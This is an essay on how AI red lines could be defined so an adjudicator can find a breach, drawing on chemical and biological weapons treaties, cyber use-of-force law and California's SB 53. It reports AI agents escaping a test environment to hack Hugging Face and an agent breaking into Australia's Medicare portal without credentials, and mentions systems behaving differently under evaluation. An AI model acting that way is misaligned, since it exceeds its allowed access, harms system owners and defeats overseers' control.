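# Defining AI red lines precisely enough to judge whether they were crossed

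## What must be settled before a breach can be found

In AI policy, a red line is a prohibition on an AI capability, behaviour or use that its drafters intend to have no exceptions. Scientists and campaigners have been asking governments for international red lines since at least 2024, and most proposals cover much the same dangers: AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, systems that escape human control, weapons that kill without human direction, mass manipulation, and harm to children. No international agreement yet states what would count as crossing one. Part of the reason is political, but much of it is drafting, because a prohibition can win wide support without giving an inspector or a judge a test to apply.

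### Naming the act and the thing

A capability is what an AI system can do, a behaviour is what it does on its own, and a use is what people do with it. Breaking into computers can be any of the three. A model that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a bank's software has a capability, even if nobody ever uses it. If the same model is given an unrelated job and breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to finish, that is a behaviour. If a criminal uses the model to attack the bank, that is a use. The evidence for a capability is test results, for a behaviour it is records of what the system did, and for a use it is facts about a person's conduct. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a regulator can test for a capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use or an outcome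 only after the misuse or harm has occurred.

Proposals often blur the distinction between what a system can do and what it does. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, divides possible lines into uses and behaviours, but defines behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capabilities. It lists a ban on systems "capable of replicating" themselves under behaviours. A system may be able to copy itself and never do it, so a tribunal would have to know whether the drafters meant to ban the ability or the act.

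A red line must define what it prohibits just as carefully. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can copy them as a file. Each running copy is an instance, and a company may run thousands of instances of one model at once. Users interact with a deployed system, which is the model together with its tools, instructions, access rights and safeguards. The same weights can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous when given a command line and stolen passwords. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does, and elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out its best possible performance.

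Legislators do not consistently distinguish models from systems either. Schwab and colleagues collected 52 legal and policy definitions of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task. Half described a model, four described a system as the European Union's AI Act defines it, and many of the rest did not make clear which they meant. The distinction matters because an obligation on a model falls on its developer, while an obligation on a system can fall on the firm that installs it.

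### The elements of a line that someone can judge

An adjudicator is the person or body that decides whether someone has crossed a line, and the trigger is the observable fact or measured value that counts as crossing it. To reach a finding, an adjudicator has to know six things:

- whom or what the line binds
- what it forbids
- the threshold, or how much of the forbidden thing is too much
- the test that shows on which side of the threshold a case falls
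- who decides
- the standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence must be, along with which side has the burden of producing it.

Drink-driving law in many countries has all six. It binds the driver and forbids driving with more than a fixed concentration of alcohol in the blood, as measured by a breath or blood test. A court decides, and the prosecution must prove its case to the criminal standard. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the driver hit anyone or was unsafe at that reading, because the legislature has already set the limit.

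When a rule leaves one element undefined, the other elements tend to stop working. Schwab and colleagues make this point about a related rule, the duty to report serious AI incidents, which they break down into an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. If a rule asks for a report "promptly" but sets no period, they observe, there is no moment at which anyone can breach it. A red line with no threshold has the same problem. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes three pillars for any future treaty: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. That is more than most proposals offer, but the pillars include neither a threshold nor a standard of proof.

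### The cyberattack clause of the Beijing statement

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is the best-known attempt to write the lines down. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, produced it in March 2024. Four of its five clauses concern self-replication or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the deception of designers or regulators. The other rules out any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

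Almost everyone can agree with that. Suppose, however, that an adjudicator had to apply it.

The clause binds "AI systems", which cannot be held responsible for a breach. Elsewhere in the statement, the scientists assign duties to developers and domestic regulators, so a reader can guess that the developer is responsible, but that guess does not resolve every case. If a company publishes a model's weights and a stranger adds tools that let it carry out attacks, the clause leaves unclear whether the company, the stranger or both have crossed the line.

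The clause also leaves unclear whether it forbids a capability, as "able to" suggests, or an outcome, as "resulting in" suggests. On the first reading, a laboratory breaches the clause on the day it finishes training a model that could carry out such an attack. On the second, there is no breach until a victim can show a loss. "Autonomously" is unclear too, because human involvement comes in degrees. A person may choose the target and leave the rest to the machine, or approve every step.

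The clause's only threshold is the word "serious". It does not specify a sum of money, whether small losses to many victims add up, or whether losses are measured in absolute terms or relative to the victim's size. A loss that would close a village clinic might be negligible to a large bank. "Equivalent harm" presumably covers harms such as a hospital outage or a stolen database. Without a way to compare these with financial losses, two honest adjudicators could disagree on identical facts.

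IDAIS mentions red teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system misbehave) and automated evaluation as possible tests, and leaves the choice of method to future work. Any test would have to be a simulation, since testers may not steal from a real bank to find out whether a model can. Someone would then have to decide what degree of success in a simulated network corresponds to "serious" losses in a real one, and no body has that job. The international audit in the statement would check whether national regulations meet global standards, not whether a given model has crossed a line.

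Proof is the element the scientists developed furthest. They put the burden on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that the lines will not be crossed, and give empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of how. But they leave the standard of proof open, because a demonstration that convinces a company's board may not convince a rival government, and a mathematical proof is a much higher bar than good test results. It is also unclear whether a line counts as crossed or merely untested when a developer fails to convince.

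In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software, according to The Straits Times's *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On the capability reading, this is strong but not conclusive evidence of a breach, because the attack would also have to be of a kind that can cause serious losses. On the outcome reading, the adjudicator needs an account of the damage and a threshold to compare it with, but the clause sets no threshold. Who is at fault is also open to argument. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. If he is right, the fault may lie in the containment that people built around the model, and the clause doesn't cover containment.

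The scientists were stating aims, so it would be unfair to call all this bad drafting. They described their list as non-exhaustive and wrote that methods to "operationalize" the lines should come before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. A version precise enough to judge against might forbid any developer to release a model that, running without human help in a test network of agreed design, takes control of a machine whose failure would cost its owner more than a stated sum. A named inspectorate would run the test and decide on the balance of probabilities. Every term in that rule is open to dispute, and a ban on release would not cover an attack that begins inside a developer's own test environment, as the July attack did.

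### Where the negotiations stand

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make the lines operational, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Although it calls for an agreement by the end of 2026, its roadmap for that date foresees only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

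A year after the launch, on 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission took up part of the theme in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland's president, who published the call, and Norway's prime minister initiated it. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Most of the text concerns mandatory testing, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. In the third point, the leaders ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

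Of the six elements, that phrase suggests where the decider might be based but does not set a threshold, since the leaders name no capability and no level. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, which is an unusual consequence, so the thresholds would work more as alarms than as prohibitions. The United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, were not part of the declaration.

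On 13 October about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI models with strong cyber capabilities and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments are not enough. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September has no formal enforcement mechanism, as CNA noted.

The most recent attempt at a worldwide text came at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, hosted by the UN and Barbados on 23 November 2026, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". The contents listed in the UN's own report, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models,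 but no prohibitions. Guterres wants states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline falls almost eleven months after the campaigners' deadline.

Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the summit's closing declaration as a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology in his opening speech. That request may be the most useful part of the summit for judging whether a red line was crossed, because without comparable assessments and common terminology, two countries cannot tell whether they have tested for the same thing.

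### What national law has to offer

Negotiators who lack agreed wording often borrow it from domestic law. Schwab and colleagues asked, among other things, whether they could do so for AI red lines. They examined twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, and coded laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, none of which defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Ninety forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

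The shortage is worst where the international campaign is most insistent. Among the prohibitions that match the campaign's domains, the researchers found a single one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capability, so a drafter in search of a national model for the Beijing cyberattack clause would come away from this sample with nothing. On loss of control there is wording, but it does not agree:

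| Source of the wording | How it addresses loss of control |
|---|---|
| Ethics texts of the United Arab Emirates | AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans |
| Assessment framework of New South Wales | Limits on self-replication, and real-time kill switches |
| India's governance guidelines | Human approval for autonomous critical actions |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A commitment by the developer not to proceed |

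An adjudicator could find the same system in breach under one of these and blameless under the next.

According to Schwab and colleagues, 56 percent of the 127 prohibitions also contain nothing on who would notice a breach. Of the rest, only 14 percent, or about eight, name a monitor other than the regulated party. Absolute bans, the form closest to a red line, lack a means of detection more often than conditional ones do, with 27 of the 39 naming none. This is probably because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal codes and ethics charters, where enforcement starts only after a complaint, while conditional bans appear in regulatory regimes that already employ supervisors.

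The study is a working paper with a non-random sample, and it excludes the United States, China, and defence and national security, where some of the missing prohibitions may well exist. The counts are also a poor guide to how strong each provision is. Even so, sampling can't easily explain why none of the twenty jurisdictions has a capability threshold, so negotiators will have to write this element, the hardest one, themselves.

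A red line can be defined in five ways. A purpose-based definition bans anything that people make or hold for a forbidden purpose, whatever it is, as chemical weapons law does. An effects-based threshold sets the line at a certain kind and scale of harm. A capability threshold is crossed when a system reaches a specified test result, so it can apply before any harm occurs. A behaviour-based line depends on what a system does on its own, in a test or in the world. Under a precedent-based approach, the content of the line is open at first and is gradually defined by decisions on actual cases.

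## Bans by purpose and bans by list in the weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force in 1997, bans purposes rather than substances, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but soldiers have also used it to choke people to death. The rule lets the treaty ban chlorine as a weapon while waterworks continue to use it.

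The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives the main arguments for a ban by purpose. Most toxic chemicals have peaceful uses as well as hostile ones, and a ban by purpose covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Prohibition is also the Convention's default, so using a poison as a weapon is unlawful even if the poison is on no list. And because the Convention forbids developing or stockpiling chemical weapons, inspectors can find a breach before anyone is hurt.

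All of this applies to AI. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the thief who exploits them, so a ban on the capability would take it away from both. Lists are also likely to be incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor or an aircraft fails, but not the ways general-purpose AI fails in open-ended environments. The paper is about estimating risk, but anyone who tried to list every capability worth banning would face the same difficulty.

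### How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose with lists

Article II of the treaty, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, contains the definition. An inspector can apply it in three steps.

1. Is the substance a toxic chemical, or a precursor (an ingredient for making one)? The definition takes in any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, whatever its origin.
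2. Does the holder intend it for a permitted purpose? The treaty allows peaceful purposes such as industry, farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.
3. Are the "types and quantities" consistent with that purpose?

A toxic chemical that fails the second or third step is a chemical weapon, even if it is still in a drum and nobody has built a shell for it.

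The third step makes the rule possible to judge. An inspector can't observe an intention, but can identify a chemical and weigh it. A pesticide company that holds several tonnes of a chemical with no use in pesticides fails the test, whatever its directors say they intended. The rule also has no minimum quantity. Milligrams of some nerve agents can kill, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, and milligrams made for a murder are a chemical weapon.

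A ban this broad does not show inspectors where to start, because factories all over the world handle toxic chemicals. The treaty therefore has three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what the OPCW may inspect. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served as weapons or pose a high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may produce in bulk. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

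The lists come with numbers that the ban lacks, and some of these depend on purpose. Under the treaty's verification rules, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a laboratory may make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine without declaring it. Protective work, such as testing gas masks, has no such exemption. For that work, a state may approve one facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year, in addition to the single small-scale plant that the treaty allows it. For Schedule 2, the declaration thresholds are 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, according to UK government guidance (2025). The OPCW may inspect only at ten times those amounts.

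Most of these figures trigger paperwork and inspection, but listing also brings a few hard limits. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member state and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with an aggregate ceiling of 1 tonne.

### The biological treaty, which has no list

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has 189 member states. Article I prohibits them from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that are not justified for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes, but it does not name any organisms.

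The Biological Weapons Convention's wording covers new agents, such as a virus that someone engineers next year, without any amendment. But the treaty has no schedules, and therefore no declaration thresholds, and it created no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other members or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

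Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose in biology than in chemistry. Ten tonnes of a nerve agent are hard to justify by a peaceful purpose, but microbes reproduce, so a vial in a vaccine laboratory can be grown into enough for an arsenal. AI weights resemble microbes more than chemicals in this respect, since the file is the same size whether its owner intends to run one instance or a million.

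### What the lists added in the Novichok case

Soviet scientists developed the nerve agents called Novichoks during the Cold War, but the CWC's schedules did not include them when the treaty entered into force. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. The attack was already illegal under the general purpose criterion, because the agent was a toxic chemical and murder isn't a permitted purpose.

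The treaty did not yet require states to declare Novichoks as Schedule 1 chemicals. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing them (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Russia objected at first, but changed its position after other states accepted its own proposal for further additions (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The member states adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019 (OPCW director-general, 2019). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost twenty months after the first proposal. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, and were the first amendment of the treaty's lists (OPCW, *Declarations Handbook*, 2022).

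Suppose a defence laboratory was already making small amounts of Novichok to test antidotes when the chemical was added to Schedule 1. Before the change, this work required no Schedule 1 declaration. Afterwards, the laboratory's government had to declare the facility and its yearly plans, accept inspections, and notify the OPCW of transfers to other states. The treaty did not spell out how these duties applied to work already under way. OPCW staff derived an answer from the existing rules in *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), which set 2 October 2020 as the deadline for declaring such laboratories.

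Less than three months after the new lists took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a nerve-agent-type chemical in his blood and urine. The OPCW (2020) reported that the chemical was similar in structure to two of the newly listed groups but was not on the list. The purpose-based ban still covered it. A list of chemicals, even one that includes whole families, can leave out a closely related one, which is why some drug laws ban "analogues" of listed drugs.

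The episode is good evidence for having both parts, but weaker evidence that better definitions produce compliance. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether the amendment solved the underlying problems of compliance and accountability or only masked them for a time. The parties to the Salisbury dispute already knew, without a new list, that poisoning people with nerve agents was forbidden. They disagreed about who had done it, which is a question for investigators.

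### The law-enforcement exemption

A purpose-based ban is only as clear as its list of permitted purposes, and one item on the CWC's list, "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", has caused trouble for decades. Under the treaty, police may use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, but the treaty does not define how much more.

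In October 2002, militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol of a powerful sedative into the building before storming it, and more than a hundred hostages died, most of them from the effects of the chemical.

The three steps do not give a clear answer. The sedative was a toxic chemical, because the definition includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation. It was not a riot control agent, since those cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure. But freeing hostages is law enforcement in the ordinary sense of the words, so Russia could claim a permitted purpose. The remaining test was whether the type and quantity were consistent with that purpose, and the treaty does not specify how much sedative a rescue may use. A critic could cite the deaths as proof that the dose was too high, while a defender could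 reply that a lower dose would have given the militants time to set off their explosives.

To address the gap, the member states decided in 2021, by vote rather than consensus, that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It had taken nineteen years to settle one method of delivery for one class of chemicals, and some states opposed the result. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect the same pressure on any exemption for policing or national security, because governments will be asking for the exemption.

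### A purpose clause for AI

A clause for AI on the CWC's model might read:

> 1. No one may develop, hold, supply or use an AI system that can substantially help a person make a biological or chemical weapon, except for a permitted purpose and only while the system's capabilities, safeguards and range of users are consistent with that purpose.
> 2. Permitted purposes are medicine, research, industry and other peaceful activities, protection against such weapons, and the safety testing of AI.
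> 3. Anyone who holds a system with a capability listed in the Annex must declare it and admit inspectors. The Annex does not limit paragraph 1.
>
> *Annex:* (a) designing new toxins or disease agents; (b) guiding an untrained person through the production of a known weapon agent; (c) operating laboratory equipment to produce such an agent without human direction.

The phrase about capabilities, safeguards and users replaces "types and quantities". The word "substantially" makes this clause less precise than the CWC. Chemists can measure toxicity, and the treaty defines a toxic chemical so broadly that there is rarely an argument about whether a chemical counts as one. It is hard to judge from test results whether a model can substantially help someone make a weapon. A purpose clause for AI therefore still needs a defined capability threshold, because a word like "substantially" leaves the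 threshold open to dispute.

The clause works best on a specialised biology tool. Suppose a company trains a model to design proteins for vaccines and offers it to registered laboratories. The purpose is peaceful, and the range of users fits it. If the model also falls under item (a) of the Annex, the company has to declare it. If the company then posts the weights online for anyone to download, the range of users no longer fits the stated purpose, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed. An adjudicator could find a breach without proving that anyone at the company intended harm. The company would still have a serious defence, because many scientists release their tools openly so that others can check and build on them, and they would call that a research purpose.

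The purpose clause rules out very little when it is applied to a general-purpose model. Vaccine research implies some limit on what a tool should do and who should have it, but "helping people with whatever they ask" implies almost none, so nearly any capability is consistent with it. The developer can truthfully say that it never intended to help with weapons.

It is also unclear whose purpose counts. If only the developer's purpose counts, a general model will almost never breach the clause. If the user's purpose counts, the same model is lawful for a nurse to use and unlawful for a poisoner. That rule is sensible for punishing the poisoner, but it doesn't help the developer decide whether to release the model. The safeguards requirement is the most useful part of the clause here. An adjudicator could hold that a company has gone beyond any peaceful purpose if it offers listed capabilities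 to the public without screening requests. But the adjudicator would then be judging the quality of the company's precautions, and purpose would be almost irrelevant.

A safety evaluation presents the opposite problem, because a legitimate one can look just like a weapons project. Evaluators may switch off a model's safeguards and push it to give the most dangerous help it can. The clause exempts this as safety testing, much as the CWC allows a protective facility its 10 kilograms. The consistency test would require the rest of the setup to fit that purpose, with a few instances on an isolated network and no outside customers. A government weapons laboratory could meet these conditions too and call its work an evaluation. Declaration and inspection would make the weapons work harder to hide, but only if the state let inspectors see what happened to the results.

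Some harms fall outside the clause because no person intended them. The CWC's drafters could assume that every weapon had a human purpose behind it, because chemicals have no aims of their own. Even if the clause covered cyberattacks, OpenAI could reply that its own purpose was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. An adjudicator could still ask whether the agents' containment was consistent with testing, but that would again mean judging precautions.

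Treating the system's own goal as the purpose would not help much. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society's record of a December 2025 expert meeting, includes a warning from participants that a system may behave one way under evaluation while pursuing different goals in the background. An adjudicator would then have to determine the system's intention from less reliable evidence than courts have for a person's.

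The Annex would also need faster updates than the CWC's schedules get. Developers release new models several times a year, so a procedure that takes twenty months would leave the list several generations behind. Each addition could cover systems already in use, so the treaty should state in advance how much time their holders get to declare them.

### Reading AI into the existing conventions

At a December 2025 meeting in London, part of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, several of the 76 experts from 16 countries preferred to anchor red lines on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the BWC, the CWC and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than draft a new clause. Litigants would bring strategic cases so that international courts could interpret the existing prohibitions as covering AI. Supporters feared that a newly negotiated treaty might be weaker than the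 existing ones. The Future Society presents this as an idea with notable support, not as a consensus of the participants.

The treaty texts give the idea some support. BWC members promise in Article III not to "in any way assist, encourage or induce" anyone to acquire biological weapons, and in Article IV to take the measures necessary to prevent the development of these weapons on their territory. A government that knowingly gave a terrorist group an AI system to design a pathogen would clearly breach Article III. A court could plausibly also hold that Article IV obliges governments to control commercial models that offer the same help.

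The definition of a chemical weapon is much harder to apply to an AI model. It covers toxic chemicals, munitions, and equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" employing those munitions. A general-purpose model is none of these, so a court would have to rely on the CWC's separate ban on assisting others. The model's generality would be a problem there too, because a company that sells a product to millions of people does not obviously "assist" the one who misuses it.

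There are practical objections as well. A court can interpret a treaty only when a suitable case comes before it, and states are often reluctant to accept an international court's jurisdiction over their weapons programmes. A court could also rule that the treaties do not cover AI models, which would leave campaigners worse off than they are now, when the question is unsettled.

States could agree on an interpretation themselves. UNODA notes that BWC members have adopted additional understandings at their review conferences, some of which define the scope of the treaty's provisions. This route seems more realistic than litigation, but it depends on the governments whose rivalry is blocking a new treaty. The Athens participants acknowledged that competition between the United States and China complicates extending old agreements as well as negotiating new ones.

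The experts at the meeting did not favour purpose-based rules everywhere. Their suggested line on weapons assistance would bar AI systems from producing molecular structures or protein sequences that "could be used" to make chemical or biological agents. This wording has no exception for peaceful purposes, so read literally it would stop much of the vaccine tool's ordinary work. On the mass collection of personal data, participants wanted to reject "intent-based justifications" because these make it too easy for companies to set people's rights aside. The same worry applies to weapons whenever a peaceful purpose is easy to claim and the quantities involved can't show whether the claim is true.

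Even a successful reinterpretation of the weapons conventions would cover only a few of the proposed red lines. The conventions contain no provisions on AI systems that copy themselves or deceive their operators, and they would not cover a cyberattack on a bank, which involves no toxin, pathogen or nuclear material.

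## Lines drawn by the harm done

An effects-based threshold sets the line at a specified amount of measurable harm, such as the losses from a cyberattack on a bank. Anyone who causes that much harm has crossed the line, whatever means they used.

One advantage of defining red lines by harm is that drafters don't have to predict the technology. "More than 50 deaths" means the same thing whether the killer used a chatbot, a thousand cooperating agents or a machine that nobody has built yet. A company also gains nothing by calling its agent an "assistant", because the label doesn't change the number of victims. The adjudicator doesn't need proof of a harmful purpose, which is hard to establish because a developer of general-purpose AI can nearly always point to a peaceful one. Above all, harm is the reason people want red lines. Few people mind that a model can find flaws in hospital software,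 but they would mind if it were used to shut down ventilators.

### Scale and effects in the law of cyber operations

Lawyers who study conflict between states have worked with a line of this kind for decades. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter (1945) forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself against an "armed attack". When states began to break into each other's networks, lawyers had to decide which intrusions counted as a use of force or an armed attack.

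The "scale and effects" test comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The judges held that sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if the operation's scale and effects would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A mere frontier incident is not enough. They found that arming and training the contras was a use of force but not an armed attack, while supplying money was only unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs. The judgment gives no figures for any of these categories.

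The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies this test to cyber operations. Experts wrote it at the invitation of the NATO-accredited Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, and it is influential but not binding. Under the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Scale and effects also determine whether it is an armed attack, but the threshold is higher. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) gives American examples of operations that would qualify as force, such as opening a dam to cause a flood or interfering with air traffic control to crash airliners. These cases are easy to judge because a bomb could have caused the same harm.

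Michael Schmitt, the American lawyer who led the Tallinn project, had proposed a method for harder cases in 1999. In the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, he recalls that he relied partly on the Nicaragua finding about arming and training guerrillas. If that is force, a state can use force without itself causing physical damage or injury, but no accepted standard showed where the lower limit lay. He suggested that states weigh several factors:

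- severity, or how badly the operation hurts people and property
- immediacy, or how quickly the effects appear
- directness, or how few steps lie between the operation and its effects
- invasiveness, or how far it penetrates systems that the target meant to protect
- measurability, or how easily the target can identify and quantify the effects
- presumptive legitimacy, or whether international law generally allows acts of that kind, as it allows propaganda.

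The manual adds military character and state involvement, and treats severity as the most important factor. It doesn't weight the other factors or set a passing threshold. The factors work best for forecasting how governments will react, which is more useful to a foreign ministry than to a judge. Measurability is also a problem in practice because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the damage from a cyber event is hard to quantify.

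States disagree most about purely economic harm, such as when an attack wipes a large bank's records and its customers lose billions, but nobody is injured. When governments drafted the Charter, they rejected a Brazilian proposal to ban economic coercion along with force. The scholarly chapter *Elements of Use of Force* argues that an act which damages something other than a person or an object probably falls outside the prohibition. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether crashing a major stock exchange would be an armed attack. In 2019, the Dutch government said it could not rule out treating a very serious financial or economic impact as force, and France said considerable economic damage could amount to an armed attack. Other governments describe the test mainly in terms of death, injury and physical damage. This body of law therefore gives drafters no agreed way to define the "serious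 financial losses" in the IDAIS statement.

An operation that does not amount to force may still be unlawful. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, part of an online guide to cyber law, mentions the ban on intervention and the obligation to respect other states' sovereignty.

### Two texts that put figures on harm

The 1976 environmental modification convention, known as ENMOD, bans turning nature into a weapon, for instance by causing an earthquake. ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, lists three conditions for a breach, all of which must hold. The use must be hostile, it must cause destruction, damage or injury to another member state, and its effects must be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators defined those words in a set of understandings, which the United Nations reproduces in its treaty series:

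| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Widespread | An area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | A period of months, or approximately a season |
| Severe | "Serious or significant" disruption or harm, whether people, natural resources, the economy or other assets suffer it |

An adjudicator can check the first two by measuring area and duration, but the definition of "severe" only replaces one adjective with two others. The understandings are in the negotiating record rather than the treaty itself, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

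Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, uses similar words to ENMOD but sets a much higher threshold. It protects the environment from widespread, long-term and severe damage, so the damage must be all three at once, whereas ENMOD uses "or" and requires only one. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, points out that lawyers also measure duration under the Protocol in decades. Damage to a forest that recovers in two years could therefore meet ENMOD's threshold but fall far short of the Protocol's.

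For AI, the clearest figures are in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a certain amount of harm in a single incident. The amount is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

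- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore depends more on the technology than a pure effects test does. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not cover an incident in which a smaller model killed a thousand people.

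SB 53 accepts a less direct causal link than the law on the use of force does. Under that law, according to *Elements of Use of Force*, a physical effect must be "sufficiently direct", which depends on the number of intervening steps rather than on how quickly the effect follows. A model that advises a poisoner is several steps away from any death, because the poisoner still has to obtain the ingredients, make the poison and use it. Under SB 53, the advice could still count as a material contribution.

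The figures are political choices. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the human threshold at more than 100 people, and its financial threshold covered "damage to rights in money or property". Legislators later halved the first number and, according to a subsequent Assembly analysis, excluded losses in the value of shares. No finding about AI makes 50 the right number, but this isn't a serious problem because people can obey an arbitrary limit, as drivers do with speed limits.

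SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days of discovering them. It does not forbid catastrophic risk, but its figures are the most precise available for a red line based on harm.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without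 an account or password. OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. The government made it public about two weeks later.

The accounts of what the agent obtained differ. OpenAI said in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and written a small test file, and that there was no evidence of access to personal information or credentials. The company later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then, its account of the retrieved material included credentials and aggregate statistics, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has consistently said that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a broader compromise of the network, according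 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

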